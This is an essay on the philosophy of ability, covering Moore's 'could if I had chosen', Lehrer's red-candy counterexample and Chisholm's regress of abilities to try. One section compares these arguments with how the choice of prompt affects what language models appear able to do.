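# Lehrer's and Chisholm's objections to "would if it tried", and how reachable the prompts are that bring out an AI model's abilities

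## The idea that an ability is what you would do if you tried

The conditional analysis of ability is the view that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. On this view, someone can swim a length of the pool because they would reach the other end if they tried, and cannot fly because they would stay on the ground however hard they tried. Philosophers took up the idea largely because of the dispute over free will, where an important question is whether a person who did one thing could have done another. In the 1960s two American philosophers, Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm, objected that a person may be unable to try. A similar problem has since arisen with AI language models, programs that write text in response to text, because a model may fail at a task when asked in ordinary words and succeed when the request takes another form.

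### From Hume's liberty to "if I had chosen"

The idea goes back at least to David Hume. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, he wanted to show that human freedom is compatible with motives regularly causing actions, and that the long dispute over the two had been about words. He proposed that liberty is only the power to act or not act as one's own will decides, so that we can stay still if we choose to and move if we choose to. He called this "hypothetical liberty" and thought that everyone has it except prisoners in chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised by Maier and Kikkert in 2025) separates the question of whether this liberty is enough for free will from the question of whether it correctly describes what people are able to do. Only the second question matters here.

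G. E. Moore gave the idea its modern form in the chapter *Free Will* of his *Ethics* (Moore, 1912). He began with a distinction that everyone draws between things that did not happen. One morning he neither walked a mile in twenty minutes nor ran two miles in five, but he could have done the first and not the second. Moore argued that "could" has more than one sense, and that in a very common one "I could have" is short for "I should, if I had chosen" ("should" being the older first-person form of "would"). In that sense a person can be able to do what they did not do, even if every event has a cause, because a different choice would have been a different cause. Moore was answering the argument that, since everything has a cause, nothing could ever have happened except what did happen.

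Moore also gave the example of a steamship that could have made twenty knots on a day when it went slower. Since a ship can't choose, he suggested that it would have made twenty knots if the men on board had chosen. On this account, the ship has the ability but the crew makes the choice.

The analysis appealed to people because it separates "did not" from "could not" without any mysterious power of the will, and defines ability without using the notion of ability. It also makes claims about unused abilities testable, since one can often arrange an attempt and see what happens. Moore also saw a practical use for it. A man who commits a crime would often have avoided it if he had chosen to, whereas a man who catches a disease would often have caught it whatever he chose. Blame or punishment might prevent a repetition only where the person's choice made the difference. Even philosophers who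 reject the analysis need to explain why it comes so close to the truth about what people can do. Moore himself was unsure of it. He knew that many readers would insist that the agent must also have been able to choose differently, an objection Chisholm later pressed, and he found no conclusive argument for or against this view.

### From choosing to trying

J. L. Austin criticised Moore's account in a lecture to the British Academy, *Ifs and Cans* (1956), pointing out that the "if" in "I can if I choose" does not behave like the "if" of an ordinary condition. From "I panted if I ran" it follows that if I did not pant, I did not run, but not that I panted. From "I can if I choose" it follows that I can, whether or not I choose to, but not that if I cannot, I do not choose to. Austin compared "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether or not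 you want them.

This counts against the view that "can" is always incomplete without an if-clause, but not against the different proposal that a sentence with "can" means the same as some sentence with "would" and "if". Austin saw the difference and suggested a better version of that proposal than Moore's, that "I can do X" means "I shall succeed in doing X, if I try". He found it only somewhat plausible, because of an example from golf.

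*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) traces how other philosophers came to adopt "try" in place of "choose". The analysis had run into trouble with "choose" because people do some things without choosing first, because stopping to choose can spoil a highly skilled performance, and because someone can choose to do a thing and fail even though they were able to do it. Philosophers considered "will", "want", "wish" and "intend" as replacements, but most of these also met counterexamples. By 1960, when P. H. Nowell-Smith defended a version of the analysis with "try", there was some agreement that it was the best word available.

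Kittle explains the advantage of "trying" by contrasting it with choosing and intending, which are separate mental events that come before an action or form part of it. An analysis that uses choosing or intending therefore takes on a theory of how action works. On the account that Kittle treats as typical, to try is to do, on purpose, whatever one thinks the action requires, provided the rest of the world cooperates. Trying to open a door is just pushing at it, described in a way that leaves open whether the door moves. Using "trying" still involves some assumptions, since an asteroid can cause a mass extinction without trying to.

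In the version that Lehrer and Chisholm considered, S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

### What makes a "would" sentence true

The analysis depends on what "would" means. David Lewis opened his 1973 book on the subject with "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". In a passage that Arregui (2025) quotes in *Counterfactuals*, he takes this to mean that kangaroos topple over in any possible state of affairs in which they have no tails and which is otherwise as much like ours as their having no tails permits. Philosophers call possible states of affairs possible worlds, and they call the ones that differ least from the actual world the closest. In general, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all of the closest worlds in which A holds.

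An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows how much this leaves unstated. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of an unstruck match, but only because there is oxygen in the room, the match is dry and there is little wind. Worlds without oxygen are further from ours than worlds with it, so they do not count. Adding the lack of oxygen to the if-clause ("if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen") makes the sentence false. Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 that it is very hard to state which facts one is holding fixed without relying on further "would" sentences. Which facts are held fixed also depends partly on context. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or he would have used catapults, depending on whether the speaker has his ruthlessness or his weaponry in mind.

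The method gives sensible results about ability in easy cases. In the closest worlds where you try to get up and make a cup of tea, you succeed, and in the closest worlds where you try to teleport to Jupiter, you fail. It also has two awkward consequences. First, the actual world is usually assumed to be closer to itself than any other world is, so if a person actually tries and fails, "they would succeed if they tried" is false at that time. Second, on Lewis's version, a "would" sentence is trivially true when its if-clause is true in no world under consideration. An agent who tries in none of those worlds would therefore pass the test for any deed.

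### Where ability and the conditional come apart

The claim that you have an ability if and only if you would do the thing if you tried can be wrong in two ways. The conditional is not sufficient if it can be true when the ability is absent. The best-known counterexample of this kind is Lehrer's person with a pathological aversion to red candy, who would take a piece if he tried but cannot bring himself to try. The conditional is not necessary if it can be false when the ability is present.

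Austin describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He did try, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Nor did he mean that he would have holed it under different conditions, since he was talking about conditions precisely as they were. He thought that an ability, in the traditional sense of the word, can occasionally fail to produce success, and for no reason.

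Defenders of the analysis reply by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball in hand and nothing to stop her serving, has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from any court, with no racquet or ball, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one, because she has learned how to serve and has done it many times. Defenders claim that the conditional analysis was only ever about specific ability. On their view, Austin lacked the specific ability to sink his putt at that moment, as the conditional implies, but kept his general ability to sink putts of that kind. This means that he could not have holed the putt, which he denied, and anyone who shares his annoyance at missing it will find that hard to accept.

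Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific abilities are more basic. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. On the other, a general ability consists in having the specific ability across some range of circumstances, which may be wide or narrow. A player who can serve only in light wind, on a well-kept court and with nobody distracting her still has a general ability to serve when she is at home in bed, but she can exercise it in few circumstances.

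### Language models and their prompts

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. To get an answer from the trained model, software picks a next word, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The software usually picks by sampling, which means drawing the next word at random, with more probable words drawn more often. The same question may therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. As with Austin's putt, one bad run shows little about what a model can do.

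The prompt is the text the model responds to. It includes the user's question, any earlier messages and, in most commercial products, instructions from the company that the user never sees. Scaffolding is software that gives the model tools (such as web search), a memory, extra steps or prewritten instructions. In a test, the prompt, the scaffolding and the sampling settings make up the background conditions. They play roughly the role for a model that oxygen and a dry match head play for a flame.

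Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, whereas a new prompt does not. Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a model decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining training safeguards like this with safeguards at deployment and monitoring afterwards. A model that declines has not done the task, though it might have done it if it had tried, which sounds much like Lehrer's case.

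So much depends on the prompt because the model's weights are the same whether the request is for a poem or for tax advice. Apart from random sampling, only the text differs from one use to another, so the model has to infer from it anything the user meant but did not write. Each word the model produces is added to the text from which it computes the next, so a small difference in the prompt can lead to a larger one in the output.

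The effects can be large. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews work in which extra whitespace or polite phrases changed models' predictions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 measurement in which the performance of Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, differed by about 45 percentage points between its best and worst prompts. One prompt tested in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) used the placeholder "ANSWER" to show Qwen3-8B where to put its answer to a mathematics problem. In 43.8% of its outputs, the model copied the placeholder and gave no answer, so its score depended on how it handled the placeholder as well as on its mathematical ability.

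Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers more than random sampling does. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a test in which models had to pick and rank twenty genes from the same list. Two prompts differed only in whether they stressed statistical significance or the size of the effect. For some models the two resulting lists had very little in common, even where each prompt produced nearly the same list every time it was run. According to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), newer models depend less on carefully made examples in the prompt but are still sensitive to phrasing, the format requested and the tools available.

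In a small experiment from February 2026, reported in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car must be there. Given only the question, the model was wrong in all 20 trials. When Jo added an instruction to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right in 17 of 20. When Jo instead told it about the car and where it was parked, it was right in only 6 of 20. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the next version, Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials when given the instruction by itself. With the same instruction inside a long prompt of the kind that commercial products use, it was right in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and in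 6 of 20 with another.

Whether Sonnet 4.5 could answer the question before Jo added the instruction depends on what the instruction did. It concerns how to lay out an answer and supplies no fact about cars, so the model already had the knowledge it needed. If a plain request makes a model try, then it tried and failed 20 times, and the conditional analysis counts it as unable. If the instruction is more like the tennis player's racquet, which she needs in order to use a skill she already has, then the model was able all along. Somebody also had to think of the instruction. A person who wanted a good answer might well write that one, but nobody would write some of the prompts that a machine finds by searching through strings of text for whatever raises the score. It is not obvious that success with one of those should count in the same way.

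## Lehrer's case of the person who cannot bring himself to try

Lehrer's example comes from his 1968 paper *Cans without Ifs*, which Gary Watson reprinted in his anthology *Free Will*. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of candy containing small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The aversion makes it impossible for him to choose to take one, so he is unable to touch a red ball. But the conditional analysis implies that he can take one, because he would if he chose to.

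### Lehrer's dispute with Aune

Lehrer was replying to Bruce Aune, who had defended the analysis a year earlier. Lehrer had previously argued that three statements could all be true of a person at once: he would do a certain thing if he chose to, he can do it only if he chooses to, and he does not choose to. The last two imply that he cannot do it. So if all three can be true together, a person can be unable to do something that he would do if he chose.

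Aune objected that Lehrer had assumed what he needed to prove. For anyone who accepts the analysis, "he would do it if he chose to" means "he can do it", so Lehrer's three statements contradict each other. Aune made a parallel argument against an analysis that nobody doubts, that a brother is a male sibling. Suppose someone says that a man is a male sibling, that he has no brothers or sisters, and that anyone without brothers or sisters is not a brother. In form, these statements are consistent, and they imply that the man is a male sibling but not a brother. It would be silly to conclude that some male siblings are not brothers, because an only child is nobody's sibling. Aune also thought appealing to intuition was useless, since people who reject an analysis will naturally find the statements against it compatible.

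Lehrer therefore had to give a reason to think his statements were compatible, so he described situations in which all of them would be true. In one, a demon has secretly put a small device in Lehrer's brain. If Lehrer does not choose to do something, the demon presses a button that paralyses him for a while. He would have acted if he had chosen to, but he is unable to act because he did not choose to. The candy example makes the same point with an ordinary mental illness.

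Lehrer expected Aune to say that the aversion makes the person unable to take the candy, and that his not choosing to has nothing to do with it. Lehrer answered that claims about causes always take the surrounding circumstances for granted. In these circumstances, which include the aversion, the person would be able to take the candy if he chose to. Lehrer ends the paper by teasing Aune, who had said that he would never grant that the statements were compatible. Perhaps, Lehrer wrote, Aune could not bring himself to grant it, though he would if he so willed.

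The example answers the comparison with brothers well. Nobody can describe a male sibling who is an only child, but a few sentences are enough to describe the man with the candy, with no apparent contradiction. A defender of the analysis can still insist that there is a hidden contradiction, but then has to explain why it seems so natural to conclude that the man cannot take the candy.

### The argument in its later form

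Lehrer's own formulation is odd in one respect. If a person can do something only if he chooses to, his ability appears and disappears with his choice. Later versions avoid this by using the man's inability to choose or, since most philosophers had come to prefer "try" to "choose", his inability to try. In the version that Kittle gives, the argument comes to this:

1. If the man tried to take a red candy, he would take one.
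2. He cannot try to take one.
3. He can take one only by trying to.
4. So he cannot take one.

According to the analysis, the first statement means that he can take one. So if the first three statements can all be true, the conditional is not sufficient for ability.

The conclusion depends on a principle from Watson's introduction to *Free Will*: if my doing one thing depends on my doing another, I am able to do the first only if I am able to do the second. For example, if the only way into a house is through a window and I can't get through the window, I can't get into the house.

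Kittle notes that we can make the third premise true by stipulating that the man, who sees what is in the bowl, takes a red candy by trying or not at all. He could presumably pick one up by accident or in the dark, but this would show only that he can take one without knowing it.

Aune raised another objection, against a similar argument of Chisholm's. Many philosophers think that choosing, like believing, is not voluntary. If so, "he cannot choose to" may not use "cannot" in the sense that matters for freedom, and the principle about windows works only if "cannot" has the same sense throughout. This objection has some force against Lehrer's original wording but much less against the version with "try", because trying to take a candy is as voluntary as anything we do.

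Kittle argues that changing "choose" to "try" made the analysis worse. A defender who uses "choose" can reply that choosing is a special kind of act, apply the analysis to every other kind, and explain the ability to choose separately. The analysis is then no longer general, but it can survive. A defender who uses "try" can't reply this way, because trying to take a candy is simply acting, not a special kind of act. Asking whether the man can try to take it is therefore the same kind of question that the analysis was meant to answer.

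### Why the example does not depend on determinism

According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), naturalistically inclined analytic philosophers widely accepted the conditional analysis until Austin and Lehrer criticised it. Many opponents already had a different objection based on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. They argued that if determinism is true, nobody is able to do anything except what they actually do, yet sentences of the form "she would have done it if she had tried" would often still be true. The analysis would therefore imply that people have many abilities they lack.

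The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a global counterexample, because it implies that the analysis might be wrong about ability everywhere. Its weakness is that it needs a separate argument that determinism rules out unused abilities. Peter van Inwagen's well-known version of that argument concerns a judge who, after calm deliberation, did not raise his hand, though raising it would have saved a criminal from execution. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before the judge was born together imply that his hand stayed down. So he could have raised it, van Inwagen argues, only if he could have made the laws or the distant past different, and nobody can do that. A defender of the analysis will reply that the judge could have raised his hand, since he would have done so if he had tried, and will reject whichever step of van Inwagen's argument conflicts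 with this. People usually adopt the analysis because they think such arguments are unsound, so the global counterexample won't persuade them.

The encyclopedia calls the candy case a local counterexample. It concerns a particular agent in a particular situation, and it assumes only that a psychological problem can take away an ability, as an injury can. People who disagree about determinism can agree on that. Lehrer rejected the analysis even though, as Watson points out, he thought freedom was compatible with determinism.

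Lehrer explains that defenders wanted to use the analysis to prove that determinism is consistent with people being able to act otherwise. That proof requires "he could have" and "he would have if he had chosen to" to be logically equivalent, which means there is no possible case in which one is true and the other false. A single possible case is therefore enough to refute the equivalence, even if nobody has ever had such an aversion to red candy. The example shows only that such a case is possible, so the analysis could still be right about most real people most of the time.

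### Would he take the candy if he tried?

The man's aversion prevents him from trying to take a red candy, so the closest possible worlds in which he tries are plausibly worlds in which he doesn't have the aversion. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, make this point about someone with a phobia of spiders. He would try to touch a spider only if he were not phobic, and then there is no reason why he would fail. The conditional "he would touch a spider if he tried" is true because of what he would do without the phobia, so we seem to learn little from it about what he can do while he has it.

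Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. It consists of analysing a statement in terms of what would happen if some condition held, while overlooking that the condition might itself change whether the statement is true. For example, it would be wrong to say that the light in a closed fridge is on if and only if you would see it shining if you opened the door, because opening the door turns it on. Vetter and Jaster describe a similar case from the literature on dispositions, which are properties such as fragility. A wire is dead, but it is connected to a device that would turn on the current as soon as anyone touched it, so it would conduct electricity if touched. In the same way, the man cannot take a red candy now, but he would be able to if he tried.

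The man still passes the test if we keep his aversion in place when we imagine him trying, as a defender might say we should because we were asking about him as he is. If the aversion rules out trying, there is no possible world in which he has it and tries. A "would" sentence is then trivially true on Lewis's account, and also on Robert Stalnaker's rival account, which Mandelkern (2024) sets out in *Week 3*, for a seminar on ability. If we instead imagine that, by a small miracle, he tries in spite of his aversion, he takes the candy, because the aversion kept him from taking it only by stopping him from trying.

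With a different aversion, one that would also freeze his hand halfway to the bowl, he would fail if he tried, and the analysis would correctly say that he cannot take the candy. But that is a different example, and Lehrer needs only one case that the analysis gets wrong.

A more promising reply concerns the meaning of "try". Suppose the man stands over the bowl for a minute, tells himself not to be silly, tenses his arm and walks away. He might well say that he tried and couldn't. In this sense he can try, but he would fail if he did, so the analysis correctly implies that he can't take a candy. In the sense Lehrer's argument relies on, he never tried, because he never began to reach. Mandelkern raises a doubt of this sort in asking whether we use "try" in a single sense when we judge such cases. A defender who gives this reply must count an inner struggle as trying to take a candy, even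 if the hand never moves. The reply also fails for anyone whose aversion prevents even an inner effort.

The only other way to avoid the problem is to admit that the conditional is true of the man but say that it shouldn't count, because he would have to be cured before he could try. That may well be correct, but it gives up the analysis, because "he would if he tried" is no longer enough for ability. We also need to know how far he would have to change to try. Several later analyses add a condition of roughly this kind.

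### Unable or only unwilling

It is less clear that the man cannot try. Perhaps he can, and just dislikes the idea more than most of us dislike anything. It helps to imagine aversions of different strengths.

Suppose first that he finds red candy slightly unpleasant. He leaves it in the bowl, but he would eat a piece to be polite if his host had made it. He can obviously take one but doesn't feel like it, and the analysis correctly implies that he can.

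Now suppose that he has a phobia. He would not take a red candy for ten dollars, but he would for a million, with his hand shaking. It would be natural to say that he was able to take one even before the offer, though with great distress. The money gives him a reason, not strength or knowledge, and reasons normally affect whether we do things we are already able to do. But a million dollars might change his state of mind so much that he becomes able to do what he couldn't do a moment earlier, just as the device makes the dead wire live when someone touches it. The conditional "he would take it if someone paid him enough" can then mislead us about his present abilities in the same way as "he would take it if he tried".

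Lehrer's example needs a man who would not try, whatever the reward or threat. *Abilities despite phobias?*, a post on the philosophy site umsu.de, considers someone who might not try to pick up a spider even if it were the only way to save their family. Such phobias apparently lead to panic attacks and complete loss of control. The post leaves open whether this person lacks an ability or has an aversion that no incentive can outweigh. The difference may be partly verbal. But if the person only has a very strong aversion, they can try but won't, and the counterexample fails.

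Someone may be able to do something even if nothing would persuade them to do it. A mother might refuse to poison her child for any sum of money or under any threat, though she would probably succeed if she tried. Most people would say she could do it but never would, while some might say she is literally incapable of it. So a defender of the analysis can ask why we should describe the man with the candy any differently.

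One answer is that the mother wants to be a person who would refuse, whereas the man may hate his phobia and wish it had less power over him. Watson's introduction describes a theory of this kind, Harry Frankfurt's, on which people have free will when they are moved by the desires they want to be moved by. The theory explains why we feel differently about the two cases, but it is not a good test of ability. If it were, the man could become able to take a red candy merely by deciding he was glad to have his phobia.

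A better answer is that panic is different from preference. If the sight of the bowl makes the man lose control of his movements, it makes little sense to say that he weighed his options and preferred not to take the candy. But a man who loses control of his movements might also fail to take the candy if he tried, so the more his phobia resembles a seizure, the less sure we can be that the conditional is true of him. If it is more like a strong preference, we can be less sure that he is unable to try. Lehrer's example needs an aversion that makes choosing impossible but would not stop him from taking the candy if he did choose to. Such an aversion seems possible, which is enough for Lehrer's purposes, but many real phobias may not be like this.

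Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, avoids phobias for a related reason, because she thinks it is not entirely clear that they impair motivation. She prefers the example of a coma patient, who cannot raise her arm. In the closest worlds where the patient intends to raise it, she is not in a coma, so she would raise it if she intended to. Nobody could say that she is merely unwilling, since the coma prevents her from forming any intention, wish or choice. Jaster's other example is a cult follower whose brainwashing prevents her from forming any motive to leave, though she would leave if she had one. Here a defender of the conditional can still say that the follower is free to go and prefers to stay. The coma case is therefore better evidence that the conditional is not sufficient for ability, even though the patient's problem is nothing like that of someone who cannot bring himself to act.

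Defenders can't answer this case by saying that the analysis is only about specific ability, as they did with Austin's putt. The man with the phobia is standing in front of the bowl, and he seems to lack the specific ability. Vetter and Jaster think that someone with a phobia of spiders also lacks the general ability to touch one.

### Having the ability and lacking the will

The remaining reply accepts that the man cannot bring himself to take the candy but denies that this affects his ability to take it. On this view, his arm works and he knows how to pick things up, so the problem is with his will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a suggestion of this strategy in Rogers Albritton's presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, *Freedom of the will and freedom of action* (1985).

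Albritton was mainly interested in the case of a man in chains, who, Elizabeth Anscombe had written, has no "freedom of will" to walk. In passages that Information Philosopher quotes, Albritton replied that chaining him up would reduce his capacity to do what he wills but leave his will as free as before. As he put it, "Where there's a will, there just isn't always a way." The man with the candy has the opposite problem, since there is a way but he lacks the will. If we can separate the will from the way, we can distinguish non-psychological ability, which he has, from psychological ability, which he lacks. The conditional analysis could then be a correct account of non-psychological ability.

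This reply is consistent, and we do sometimes talk this way. Vetter and Jaster report Kadri Vihvelin's view of a patient whose coma prevents her from trying to raise her arm but leaves intact whatever would raise it. On this view, we may say in some contexts that she is able to raise her arm but unable to try, while in others we ignore this distinction and say that she cannot raise it. Jaster similarly allows that, in one good sense, a world-famous juggler can still juggle while in a coma. She adds that in an equally good sense the juggler can't, and that the analysis does not account for that sense.

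The encyclopedia's objection is that our ordinary notion of ability includes both kinds of requirement. Watson supports this with the example of a nudist club member who stays dressed at the dinner table. His clothes are not glued on, he knows how to undress and nobody would stop him, so he seems able to take them off. But if we learned that he stayed dressed only because of a phobia about exposing himself, Watson says, we would doubt that he was able to undress there and then. A defender who limits the analysis to non-psychological ability is no longer analysing the ability we doubt he had.

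Moore and others wanted the analysis to capture the sense of "could have done otherwise" that matters to freedom and blame, and the limit also undermines that purpose. If the other diners had been about to blame the man for staying dressed, learning about his phobia would probably change their minds, even though his fingers could undo buttons. An account of ability that ignores the phobia therefore can't explain why he is excused.

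Finally, many abilities are exercised entirely in the mind, and it is hard to see what their non-psychological part would be. Vetter and Jaster imagine a coma that prevents a patient, Betty, from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one mental state to the next. If she somehow started adding 279 and 315 in her head, these mechanisms would carry her through to the answer. They conclude that there is a very good sense in which she cannot do the sum, because having an ability, in at least one important sense, requires being able to start.

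## Chisholm's objection and the regress of abilities to try

Betty's case suggests that an account of ability should require being able to start. Chisholm (1964) argued for a similar requirement in *Human Freedom and the Self*, a lecture about responsibility that he gave four years before Lehrer's paper appeared. Chisholm thought that if a man is responsible for shooting someone, there was a moment when he could have fired and could also have held his fire. He argued that this could not be so if earlier events had caused the shot, even if those events were the man's own beliefs and desires. A man overwhelmed by a flood of desire would then be no more responsible than a badly built dam that breaks in a flood. Chisholm discusses the conditional analysis as a stratagem for avoiding this conclusion, and he attributes it to the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards as well as to Moore.

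### Three statements about a murderer

The argument concerns three statements:

- (a) He could have done otherwise.
- (b) If he had chosen to do otherwise, then he would have done otherwise.
- (c) He could have chosen to do otherwise.

The stratagem is to claim that (a) and (b) mean the same thing. Statement (b) is consistent with determinism. The murderer's perceptions, beliefs and desires may have caused him to fire, and it may still be true that he would have held his fire if he had chosen to. Similarly, the flood caused the dam to break, but the dam would have stayed intact without the flood. So if (a) and (b) mean the same thing, (a) is also consistent with determinism.

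Chisholm accepted that (b) is consistent with determinism but denied that it means the same as (a). Suppose the murderer could not have chosen to hold his fire. Then he could not have done anything but shoot, even if he would have held his fire had he chosen to. We can therefore infer (a) from (b) only if we can also assert (c). Chisholm noted that defenders might replace "chosen" with "tried", "set out", "decided", "undertaken" or "willed". The same objection applies to each verb, since we can always ask whether the man could have done that.

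Aune, who also argued with Lehrer, attacked the step from "he could not have chosen to" to "he could not have done it". According to Kittle's *Free will and the ability to do otherwise* (2015), Aune reported that Chisholm had misstated the argument in a 1966 article and had sent him a corrected version. The corrected version adds the premise that the man would not have acted otherwise without choosing to. Aune granted that the step is valid for some meanings of "could not", but he thought that some of these meanings have nothing to do with freedom. For example, suppose a woman's choice to work for another hour is enough to cause her to do so. Given that choice, in one sense she can't do anything else, but this doesn't make her unfree.

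Kittle answers that the woman controlled her choice, and that only its consequences were unavoidable. Lehrer's man, who is averse to red candy, cannot make the choice in the first place. This seems right, because Aune needed an example of someone who could not have chosen differently but could still have acted differently, and the woman is not such a case.

### Deriving the regress

Chisholm's lecture stops at (c). But (c) is itself a claim about what someone could have done, so a defender of the conditional analysis has to explain it. If we use "try" instead of "choose", (c) becomes "he could have tried to do otherwise", which the analysis turns into "he would have tried to do otherwise if he had tried to try".

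The new conditional doesn't contain "could", but Chisholm's objection applies to it too. The conditional might be true of a man who was unable to try to try, just as (b) might be true of a man who was unable to choose. A defender who agreed to add (c) therefore has no good reason not to add "he could have tried to try", which brings "could" back.

We can write this in symbols. Let Can(A) mean that S can do A, let T(A) mean that S tries to do A, and let X > Y mean that if X were so, Y would be so. The original analysis is that Can(A) is true if and only if T(A) > A. Adding Chisholm's condition gives the first line below. Since trying is also something that S does, the same rule applies to trying, and then to trying to try:

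1. Can(A) if and only if T(A) > A, and Can(T(A)).
2. Can(T(A)) if and only if TT(A) > T(A), and Can(TT(A)).
3. Can(TT(A)) if and only if TTT(A) > TT(A), and Can(TTT(A)).

The first line requires that the man with the candy would take a piece if he tried, and that he can try. The second line explains "he can try" as "he would try if he tried to try, and he can try to try". Each line replaces one "can" with a conditional and another "can", so after a hundred lines we would still have a "can" to explain.

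### Who first saw it

Parts of this series are much older than Chisholm's lecture. Moore took the second step in his 1912 chapter on free will, where he suggested that "we could have chosen" might mean that we would have made the choice if we had chosen to make it. He thought this was often true, because people sometimes make an effort to get themselves to choose something.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad went further in *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934), where he asked what must be true of an action before we can say that someone ought or ought not to have done it. His example is a man who gradually becomes addicted to morphine. At every stage, the man would have avoided the drug if he had willed strongly and persistently enough. Early on, we would say that he ought to have resisted, but by the end we are inclined to think that "ought" no longer applies, because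 he could no longer have willed so strongly. The conditional remains true throughout while the ability disappears, much as in Lehrer's candy example.

Broad then considered whether "he could have willed it" might mean that the addict would have willed more strongly if he had made different decisions earlier in life, since past choices shape our habits and strength of will. But if he could not have made those different decisions either, it is irrelevant what would have followed from them. Broad thought it useless to appeal to still earlier decisions, because that would repeat a step that had already failed. He concluded that the "could" we need cannot mean "would have, if some condition had been met."

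Broad therefore deserves the credit for the series, at least in a version about willing. Chisholm's contribution in 1964 was to state the missing condition clearly. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen explained why that condition is so hard to add. According to Kittle's thesis, he imagined a defender who adds that S "CAN" try, with the capitals marking a new meaning. If S can CAN-try without being able to try in the ordinary sense, the candy case is a counterexample again, so the new "CAN" must imply the ordinary "can". But anyone who could explain such a "CAN" could probably use it to explain ability directly, without any conditional. This is only a suspicion, because the new "CAN" might imply the ordinary one and yet be too narrow to replace it.

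### When a regress is harmless

An endless series is not always a problem. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and it is true that this is true, and so on forever. This series is harmless because the first fact settles all the others. But suppose you ask your neighbour for a cup of sugar, and she promises to give you one as soon as she gets it from the next neighbour, who makes the same promise, and so on. If nobody has any sugar to begin with, you won't get any, however long the street is. A regress is vicious when each member depends on the next in this way. An infinite regress is therefore only a premise in a larger argument, which also needs a reason for thinking that the particular series is vicious. Gratton examines the regress's role as a premise in *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?*

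The regress of abilities is harmless if we think of it only as a list of what a person can do. Someone who can raise her arm can also try to raise it and, if it makes sense to say so, try to try to raise it. There may be infinitely many such truths about her, but she doesn't need any extra strength or practice for them to hold.

The regress is vicious if we want to explain what ability is. To find out whether the man can take a red candy, we have to find out whether he can try, and for this we have to find out whether he can try to try. Every stage leaves another question of the same kind to settle. Broad's series shows that even a finite series has this problem. It goes back through a person's earlier decisions and must end, since nobody has been making decisions forever, but the earliest decision raises the same question as the latest.

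### Whether trying to try is just trying

A defender might hope to stop the regress by denying that trying differs from trying to try. Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue for this view in *Trying without fail*. If you ask people to lift a rock using only their minds, most will stare at it and screw up their faces, and they will have tried. It would be odd for one of them to say, "I didn't try, but I did try to try," since a different facial expression would hardly have turned trying to try into trying. And if someone advises you to try to try something impossible, you can follow the advice just by trying something impossible.

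If this is right, TT(A) is the same as T(A). The conditional in the second line, "he would try if he tried to try", then becomes "he would try if he tried", which is true of everyone. So explaining "he can try" by this conditional alone adds nothing to the original analysis. The man with the aversion counts as able to try, and since he would take a candy if he tried, the analysis still implies that he can take one.

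Suppose the defender instead keeps the "can" in the second line. The line then amounts to "he can try if and only if he can try and would try if he tried". It is trivial that he would try if he tried, so this reduces to "he can try if and only if he can try". This avoids the endless series but is circular. It is true whether or not he can try, so we learn nothing about him from it.

This result requires only that anyone who tries to try does try, so some objections to Holguín and Lederman's view don't affect it. For example, a yoga teacher tells a student to breathe from the diaphragm without trying to, but the student does it too deliberately. The student seems to have tried without trying to try. Holguín and Lederman reply that the student did try to try, but not consciously. Even if they are wrong, the example doesn't show that someone can try to try without trying.

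An objection that would matter more assumes that you can try to do something only if you think you might succeed. Someone who knows that squaring a circle is impossible then couldn't try to do it, but might mistakenly think they could try, and so try to try. Holguín and Lederman reject the idea that trying requires any hope of success. You can try your hardest to push over a brick wall that you know won't fall, for exercise or to show buyers how strong it is. The demonstration wouldn't show the wall's strength if you were only pretending to try.

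Their view concerns a very permissive sense of "try", in which the slightest effort counts. In everyday speech, "try" often means something more demanding, and then trying to try can fail. If trying requires reaching for the bowl, then the man who stood over it, told himself not to be silly and walked away tried to try and failed. The conditional "he would try if he tried to try" is then false of him, so the second line correctly implies that he can't try.

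This helps only with someone whose aversion stops him at that stage. A man who cannot begin the inner struggle passes both tests, since the closest worlds in which he struggles are plausibly worlds in which his aversion is weaker. We could add every conditional in the series at once and leave out "can", which would avoid the circle. But a man who is blocked before the first effort would satisfy the whole infinite list, so we would again wrongly count him as able to take the candy.

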